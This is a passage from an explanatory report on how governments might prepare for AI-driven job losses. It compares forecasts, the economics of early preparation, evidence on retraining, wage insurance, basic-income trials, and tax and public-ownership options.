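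Heads of AI companies made better predictions than most, though slightly too optimistic ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September and counted four as misses, including Hinton's on radiologists and Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. But some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said in early 2026 that AI wrote almost all of their code. Todd suggests that when company leaders predicted something within six months, it was better to expect it in six to eighteen.

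Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. So people have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve and overestimate how fast those improvements would remove jobs. The failed predictions about jobs are a good reason to expect job losses to come later than predicted, but they give little reason to expect AI to stop improving. They are also weaker evidence about systems that could do a whole job, since Hinton was wrong partly because AI at the time could do only some of a radiologist's work.

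### Is it worth preparing early?

A government does not need to think disruption likely in order to prepare for it, just as a homeowner does not need to expect a fire to buy insurance. Suppose that a standby scheme costs 0.4 per cent of one year's GDP in total and would avert a loss of 4 per cent of GDP if severe disruption came. These figures are invented to show the reasoning. The scheme pays for itself if

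chance of severe disruption × 4 > 0.4

which means a chance above 10 per cent. If the scheme averted only half the loss, the chance would have to exceed 20 per cent.

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, who on average gave a 14 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. That is above the 10 per cent chance of severe disruption at which the scheme breaks even, but rapid progress might not cause severe disruption, and most of these economists expected its economic effects to be fairly gradual. If rapid progress led to severe disruption only half the time, the chance of both would be 7 per cent, and the scheme would not be worth its cost unless slower progress could also cause severe disruption.

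The calculation also compares preparing now with never preparing. A government can wait, watch and build the scheme only if disruption begins. It then saves the 0.4 per cent in every future where nothing happens, but its late scheme averts less of the loss:

| Loss a late start would still avert | Chance above which it pays to start now |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 1% of GDP | 12% |
| 2% of GDP | 17% |
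| 3% of GDP | 29% |

The case for starting early depends heavily on how much worse a late start would be. If a government could build nearly as good a scheme after the first mass layoffs, it should probably wait unless it thinks disruption is quite likely.

Governments can deliver some kinds of help quickly. In 2020 the US government paid most households within weeks of Congress voting for pandemic cheques, because the tax agency already had their details. New institutions take longer. President Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in August 1935, but monthly pensions did not begin until January 1940. If Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario became recognisable at the end of 2027, when it begins to diverge from the other two, a government would have about two years before unemployment reached 12 per cent.

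Starting late also does more harm when losses are hard to reverse. Many of AT&T's former telephone operators and Pennsylvania's displaced workers were still worse off years later. Late financial help can pay such workers' bills but cannot restore the years they would have spent building a career. If full automation weakened voters' bargaining power, starting late could also make it impossible to pass the laws. Lost GDP does not measure these harms, so the 10 per cent threshold is probably too high for policies that protect against lasting harm.

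Preparing early can be expensive if governments prepare for the wrong thing. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) warns that official statistics arrive so late that governments may commit billions to skills AI has already displaced. Governments that act on forecasts instead can also misjudge which skills will be needed. A government that followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would now be short of them. New taxes and benefits are also hard to change once people have a stake in keeping them, and a tax that discouraged useful AI would make people poorer if the disruption never came.

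These costs are a reason to prefer preparations that are easy to reverse or that take effect only when needed. Better statistics are useful whichever forecast is right. A legislature could also pass a law that automatically extends unemployment benefits once unemployment rises above a set level. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* ties its measures to levels of unemployment in this way, and Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* points out that the measures depend on improving economic statistics first. Laws with such triggers are less suitable for spreading ownership of capital, because shares may already be expensive by the time the trigger is reached.

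### How much attention does economic disruption deserve?

People who disagree about AI's effect on jobs may still agree on some preparation. Tawil finds that the alarmed, patient and excited camps mostly disagree about how quickly firms will be able to use AI for real work and how quickly new jobs will appear. They disagree less about what governments should do if a particular outcome occurs. He also thinks the camps could be right at different times. The patient camp might look right for several years while adoption is slow, until a research breakthrough removes the obstacles and jobs disappear quickly.

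Narayanan and Kapoor, of the patient camp, call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, whose effects could be large but will come slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, and they warn against treating disappointment with the GPT-5 model as support for their view. Their argument is mainly about how slowly organisations change, so it would be refuted by a rapid rise in the share of work that firms hand over to AI, but not by Todd's finding that AI improved faster than expected.

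On this view, drastic measures are premature, and governments have time to learn from early cases. But Tawil reports that even most of those who favor patience think governments should be ready in case adoption speeds up. Many economists hold a similar position, according to an article that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes. Most see little evidence of disruption yet, but they have begun to take the possibility seriously and worry that policymakers are not ready.

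In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat economic disruption as one challenge among many. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Governments would then also face new weapons, attempts to seize power with AI, and questions about the rights of digital minds, all within a few years. If they are right, a government could pay every displaced worker generously and still be badly unprepared for these other challenges.

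Some people who worry about catastrophe regard the debate about jobs as a distraction. An AI system that escaped human control, or that helped someone start a pandemic, could do far more harm than a recession and might leave no one alive to compensate. Legislators have limited time, and a law on retraining would not prevent either disaster. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their scenarios. The day before Axios reported on those scenarios, three other researchers at Anthropic warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

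This is a good argument against letting jobs crowd out every other concern, but a weaker one against preparing for job losses at all. Labour ministries and safety researchers mostly do different work with different budgets, and they share some needs, such as reliable information about what the newest systems can do. The two concerns compete most directly for legislators' attention, and legislators should not delay a measure to prevent an irreversible catastrophe until they have passed an unemployment bill.

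### What can today's job losses tell us?

Young graduates' difficulty finding office jobs is weak evidence that transformative AI is coming, although people who want governments to prepare often cite it. An ordinary technology would also displace some workers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI is coming. She puts the chance of a fall in junior hiring at 80 per cent if it is coming and 60 per cent if it is not. Seeing the fall should raise her estimate only to 25 per cent. Her estimate should rise by less if interest rates or remote work explain part of the fall. The speed at which AI learns to do new kinds of work is much better evidence.

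Today's displacement resembles the larger problem in some respects. A few people bear most of the losses, the gains are spread widely or go to owners, and nobody can be sure which job losses AI caused. A government that learns to identify displaced workers and pay them promptly will be better able to help a larger number later. But today's displaced workers can still look for other work, and taxes on people with jobs can fund their benefits. Neither would be true under full automation, so success with a few hundred thousand graduates would not show how to support a population without wages. Displaced workers also deserve help for their own sake.

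Job losses probably matter most for preparation because they get attention. Voters understand a daughter who cannot find work more readily than a forecast of labour's share of income, and legislators respond to voters. That attention could lead legislators to fund better statistics and pass standby laws, but it could also lead them to protect particular occupations from AI, which would do little for people in other jobs. The attention may also fade. If campaigners predict mass unemployment by 2030 and it does not arrive, voters may dismiss the next warning as they now dismiss the warning that AI would replace radiologists. A standby law triggered by measured unemployment avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone predicting the right year.

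## Which preparations have been shown to work?

The preparations with the best evidence help people move from one job to another, so they work only while employers are hiring. With that evidence, a government can choose with some confidence how to help a translator who loses her job in 2027. Nobody has tested a policy in an economy without wages, because none has existed, so a government has to rely mostly on theory when it plans for full automation.

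### Retraining for industries that are hiring

Government retraining in the United States has a mixed record, with few large and lasting gains. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, examine a more successful kind, which prepares people for jobs in a particular industry, such as health care or information technology (IT). A typical programme has four stages:

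1. The organisers, usually a community group, find out which well-paid jobs local employers need to fill.
2. They screen applicants, often for motivation and for basic reading and maths.
3. Trainees learn the work and earn a certificate that employers recognise, often within six months.
4. The organisers help them find a job and keep in touch with them and their employers afterwards.

Four trials tested eight of these programmes on 6,465 people, most of them poor and without a degree. The organisers offered places at random to applicants who passed the screening. By the second year, people offered a place in the shorter programmes were earning between 14 and 39 per cent more than those who missed out. The gains lasted, unlike those from many earlier training schemes. Year Up, which follows six months of classes with a six-month internship, still raised earnings by 34 per cent in the fifth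 year. Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs, and a small part came from more people being in work. One New York provider, which trained people mainly for environmental clean-up, had little effect.

These results may not carry over to people displaced by AI. The trainees were mostly moving up from low-paid work or unemployment, whereas a financial analyst who retrains as a nurse may take a pay cut. Some of the best results also came from courses in entry-level IT, and AI can now do much of that work. One such course, run by Per Scholas in New York, raised second-year earnings by 26 per cent for people who enrolled between 2011 and 2013.

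The number of vacancies also limits how many people training can help. If a hospital needs 50 technicians, a course for 50 people may work very well, but most people who take a course for 5,000 will not get one of those jobs. Under full automation, there would be no vacancies to train for.

### Topping up the pay of people who take worse jobs

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when their new job pays less than the old one. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Those aged 50 or over could receive half the difference for up to two years. According to The Century Foundation, a think tank, the payments were capped at $10,000 in total, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. A machinist who went from $44,000 to $36,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

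*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. The data cover 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Americans can also get disability benefits more easily from the age of 50, which draws some of them out of work. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted the change at age 50 among workers whom the government had rejected for the trade programme.

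Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference had faded by the fourth. Over four years, they earned at least $18,000 more, excluding the subsidy, than workers slightly too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. The gain came mainly from returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers settled for worse jobs, and calculated that the government collected more in extra taxes and saved more on unemployment benefits, taken together, than it spent.

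The programme still offered the younger workers longer unemployment benefits if they trained. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and this training may have similar effects in the long run. Trials in Canada and Germany found small or unclear effects, perhaps because their rules made the money hard to claim. Canadians, for example, had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks.

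The American limits would also make the scheme nearly useless for well-paid office workers. The product manager in Citrini Research's story, whose pay fell from $180,000 a year to $45,000, would lose $270,000 over two years and receive $10,000. A more generous scheme could cover more of her loss, but it might no longer pay for itself.

Wage insurance might also work less well if millions of people used it. A few displaced workers can find jobs sooner by searching harder, but if a whole profession does so, some of them take jobs that others would have got. Hyman and colleagues leave this out of their calculation. Under full automation, few people would have wages for the insurance to top up.

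### Creating jobs instead of sending cheques

If private employers stopped hiring, governments could create jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, argues in *On AI* (2026) that governments should aim for full employment rather than accept permanent joblessness in return for a universal payment. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for jobs in caregiving, education and public services, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

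His reasons are that work provides purpose and company as well as money, that employers have to offer better pay when workers can easily find another job, and that equal payments to everyone could use up the money for creating jobs. Employing 10 million people at $50,000 a year would cost $500 billion in wages, while paying $12,000 a year to each of about 265 million American adults would cost almost $3.2 trillion.

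Giving someone a public job, though, usually costs more than sending them a cheque, because public works also need supervisors, transport and housing. President Roosevelt's advisers told him this in the 1930s, when unemployment had reached 24.9 per cent, but he chose jobs to preserve people's self-respect. Sperling cites research showing that men who joined one of the resulting programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives. This supports public jobs as a way to help young people, but it does not show that the men did better than they would have with the same money in cash.

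Governments can already run large employment programmes. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) reports that South Korea provided work for about 840,000 people over 60 in 2021. Governments can also pay firms to keep staff on shorter hours. Germany did this in the 2008 financial crisis, when it was the only large rich economy to avoid a rise in unemployment. These subsidies help when demand will recover, but they only delay job losses if AI has permanently replaced the work.

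After full automation, machines could do public jobs for less, so those jobs could continue only if people valued them. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports an earlier result by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that governments should then make payments conditional on work only if work has benefits that people overlook or that go to others. A daily routine is an example of the first, and a more stable society is an example of the second. Without such benefits, people are better off receiving the money and choosing whether to work.

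Sperling would say that work clearly has such benefits, and points to the poor health, divorces and early deaths that follow long unemployment. But those harms occur in a society where most people work and the unemployed are short of money. Nobody knows how much of that harm would remain if everyone had an income and few people had jobs.

### Steering technology towards helping workers

Governments could also try to influence which technologies companies develop. In a 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed that the US government should:

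- tax labour and capital more equally, so that the tax system stops favouring machines
- pay for research on AI that makes workers more productive
- limit the use of AI to monitor workers
- build up its own expertise in AI, partly to judge which tools schools and hospitals should buy.

The tax proposal has the most evidence. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that American taxes took between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent of the income from labour, but only about 5 per cent of that from equipment and software. This difference means a firm can save money by automating a task even when the machine uses more resources than the worker did, so the tax system can produce "so-so" automation. They calculated that the best mix of taxes in their model would raise employment by about 4 per cent.

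The other proposals are harder to assess. Acemoglu and Johnson point to renewable energy as a case where public policy changed the direction of research, but a solar panel is easier to identify than a tool that helps workers. Similar software raised pay for accounting clerks but lowered it for inventory clerks. Officials would have to predict such effects before anyone had used the product, and a company could describe almost any program as an assistant.

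Steering also requires valuable human work for technology to assist. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that steering becomes ineffective once AI has severely reduced the value of labour. Governments could still encourage technology that makes housing, food or medicine cheaper, which would help people however they got their income.

### Cash for people who may not work

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. OpenResearch, a non-profit funded in part by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran the largest American trial of a similar payment. From late 2020 it paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people, chosen by the same lottery, received $50 a month for comparison.

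Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the first results on work in 2024. Recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group, although the estimated fall was somewhat larger in a later revision. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and the share who worked or looked for work fell by 2 percentage points. They spent much of the freed time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, though younger recipients may have studied more. In a companion study, stress and food shortages fell sharply in the first year, but these benefits soon faded, and physical health did not measurably improve.

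The trial therefore disappointed people who hoped that cash would help recipients into better careers, but it did raise recipients' incomes. They got $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group and gave up about $1,500 of other income, so they ended up nearly $10,000 a year better off.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all residents a smaller sum, a yearly dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend. They found no fall in total employment, although the share of people working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that the dividend led some people to work less, but residents' extra spending created enough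 local jobs to offset this.

Neither case shows what would happen if a whole population lost its earnings. Recipients in Texas and Illinois could still look for work, and shops and landlords had no reason to change their prices for so few people. Everyone also knew the payments would end. Alaska's dividend is permanent and almost universal, but it is worth less than two weeks of typical full-time pay. In both cases, the funding did not depend on the recipients' own taxes, and the surrounding economy still depended on wages.

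The trials were also designed to test whether people work less when they receive cash, which would matter less under full automation. An economy that depends on workers loses output when people work less. If machines could do everything, that loss would be small, and the difficult questions would be who paid for the cash and whether they would keep paying.

### Why wage taxes stop being enough

A government that loses revenue because labour's share of income has fallen can raise the tax rate on wages, but only up to the point where people work so much less that revenue falls. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a wage tax could raise. As a share of the economy's output, it is

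labour share ÷ (1 + elasticity × labour share)

where the elasticity measures how strongly people reduce their hours when take-home pay falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

American taxes raise about 25 per cent of GDP in total. If the labour share fell below about 29 per cent, a tax on wages alone could not raise that much. In practice, the shortfall would begin at a much higher labour share, because no government wants to tax all wages at 80 per cent. Revenue in dollars could still rise if AI made the economy much larger, but capital owners' income would rise too, and a wage tax does not reach it.

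While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxes to consumption. A 25 per cent sales tax takes a fifth of what people spend, whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. It does not discourage saving, because the rate stays the same over time. A consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 per cent to replace all current American taxes. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people, so the tax alone takes a larger share of their income, but paying everyone an equal amount from the proceeds would more than make up for it.

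An owner who reinvests nearly everything pays very little consumption tax. In a standard economic model this doesn't matter, because wealth benefits nobody until somebody consumes it. But people who worry about concentrated wealth also worry about influence, which a billionaire can gain by controlling companies while consuming little.

Consumption taxes would fail more completely if AI systems, or a few owners with no use for more consumption, kept most of what the economy produced. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a forest. In their simplest model, the government should take about 4 per cent of the AI systems' capital each year, the rate at which people typically discount the future. If that capital would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year, the capital and the payments to people would both still grow by about 15 per cent. Taking half would bring in over 12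 times as much in the first year, but the capital would then shrink by 40 per cent a year. Different assumptions about how people value future income raise the best rate to about 11 per cent. All of this assumes that a government could still collect the tax from the AI systems.

### Taxes on capital, compute and AI use

Taxes on capital reach owners directly, but can discourage them from investing. Economists therefore separate the return an investor needs from anything above it, which they call rent. If investors will build a data centre for a return of 8 per cent and it earns 20 per cent, the government could in principle take the other 12 percentage points and they would still build it. But rent is hard to identify. Investors in a successful AI company took the risk that it would fail, so some of their high return may be compensation for that risk.

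Proposals to tax AI differ in what they tax:

- **Compute and robot taxes** fall on the machines. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid them while AI still needs encouragement to invest, and use them once AI systems absorb most output.
- **Token taxes** fall on the text, images or other output that a model generates. They work like a sales tax if they apply only to consumers. If a law firm also has to pay, the tax makes every contract it handles more expensive.
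- **Land and energy taxes** fall on things that AI needs and that are hard to move or hide.

Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to lose their value in the long run. If AI software becomes abundant, it will earn little, and most income will go to the owners of the chips and robots that run it. So if AI can do every essential task, they favour taxing physical capital or spreading its ownership. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests doing this before anyone builds the machines. Governments would auction a limited number of permits for robots and compute, and share the revenue among citizens.

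A tax on AI companies' profits may raise too little when workers first need it. In Jackson and Kanik's model of a single dominant AI producer, the producer's profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI replaces. During that period, fully compensating those workers also requires taxing people whose pay AI has raised, such as machine learning engineers. Later, the profits grow large enough to cover the whole cost.

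Capital can also leave, which makes any national tax on it hard to sustain. Suppose a data centre earns 10 per cent a year wherever it is built. A country that takes half of that leaves the owner with 5 per cent, while a neighbour that takes a fifth leaves 8 per cent. The owner will build the next data centre in the neighbouring country. The first country can then cut its tax or accept a shrinking share of the world's data centres.

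International agreements could prevent this, but they are fragile. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. In January 2026, after pressure from the US government, they agreed to exempt American groups, including most of the largest AI companies, from its main provisions. A country acting alone would do better to tax land, or to base a company's tax on its sales there, since a firm cannot move its customers abroad. A sales-based tax helps a large market such as the United States much more than a small one.

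### Owning the machines

A government that owns shares receives part of the profits without having to tax them. It is also insured against the loss of wage taxes. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to labour and 40 to capital. The government collects 30 per cent of wages and owns a tenth of the capital. If AI doubles total income and cuts labour's share to 20 per cent, the two sources change as follows:

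| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 18 | 12 |
| Income from public shares | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 28 |

A public fund can invest abroad, so it can profit from companies wherever they put their data centres. Norway's fund, which holds only foreign assets, earns money from American technology companies that Norway cannot tax. This is a serious advantage over a national capital tax, especially for small countries.

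The main obstacle is paying for the shares. Norway and Alaska had oil, but a country without such a windfall has to raise taxes, borrow or require companies to hand over some of their stock. Borrowing to buy shares is risky because the government still owes the money if AI is less profitable than expected and share prices fall. Requiring companies to give up shares resembles a tax on capital, and founders who expected it would have less reason to start a company. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share any exceptionally large profits.

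Governments could give the shares to citizens instead of keeping them, an idea called universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, since poor people might sell them to rich people and the original inequality would return. Such a ban would protect people's future income, but someone facing eviction could not sell her largest asset. AI Frontiers reports that Autor and Neil Thompson want experiments to begin now, because spreading ownership widely could take decades.

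Alaska's fund shows that ownership does not guarantee the payments. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators could set the dividend each year. The fund survived, but residents had no enforceable right to a particular share of its earnings. A citizen who held the shares in her own name would have a stronger legal position.

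### What governments and companies have adopted

By late 2026 governments had proposals for nearly every form of disruption, but few policies designed for AI. American law has supported industry-specific training since 2014. The trade programme that provides wage insurance to displaced workers stopped accepting new groups in July 2022, after Congress let its authorisation lapse. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that announce mass layoffs whether AI or automation is a reason, which may improve the statistics but provides no payments to workers.

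Growiec and colleagues write that no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income. The Marshall Islands comes closest to an exception. In November 2025, it began paying each resident citizen about $200 every three months from a trust fund. No large country has a comparable program.

The United States has taken small steps towards wider ownership. Under a law passed in July 2025, each American child born between 2025 and 2028 receives $1,000 in a fund that tracks American shares. At a 7 per cent annual return, that would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child turns 18. The government also took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it did so to support domestic manufacturing, not to pay citizens a dividend.

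Existing technology taxes mostly have other purposes. France and Britain tax some of the revenue of large online platforms, whether or not they use AI. South Korea reduced a tax break for firms that invest in automation rather than taxing robots, though newspapers called it the first robot tax.

AI companies have mostly contributed data, research and proposals. Anthropic publishes figures on how people use Claude, and its policy framework recommends measures to governments. Jackson and Kanik quote OpenAI's 2026 call for governments to rely more on taxing capital, and Dario Amodei's remark that the solution will involve "taxes on people like me". Such statements may make legislation easier to pass, but they don't commit the companies to anything until it passes.

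OpenAI's history shows how a voluntary promise can change. The company originally limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025 it dropped the limit and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent. That stake could still pay for a great deal of public benefit, but the non-profit decides how to spend the money, and displaced workers have no claim on it.

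The table summarises what each policy could do at three levels of disruption. Mild displacement means some occupations shrink while others hire, and severe displacement means unemployment stays above 10 per cent for years.

| Policy | Mild displacement | Severe displacement | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-specific retraining | Worked in several trials | Too few vacancies | No jobs to train for |
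| Wage insurance | Worked for Americans around 50 | Less effective when many compete for the same jobs | Almost nothing to top up |
| Public jobs | Useful for young people and other groups who struggle to find work | Could employ millions, at a high cost per person | Only worthwhile if work itself benefits people |
| Steering technology | Plausible but untested | Weaker as labour loses value | Can only make goods cheaper |
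| Cash payments | Raise incomes, with a small fall in work | Help if the government can still raise revenue | Necessary for people without capital; untested |
| Consumption taxes | Reliable source of revenue | Can replace lost wage taxes | Fail if little output goes to human consumption |
| Taxes on capital and compute | May discourage useful investment | Useful supplement, but capital can leave | Main source of revenue, if countries cooperate |
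| Public funds and shared ownership | Modest income, slow to build | Income grows as wage taxes shrink | Could support everyone if large enough and legally secure |
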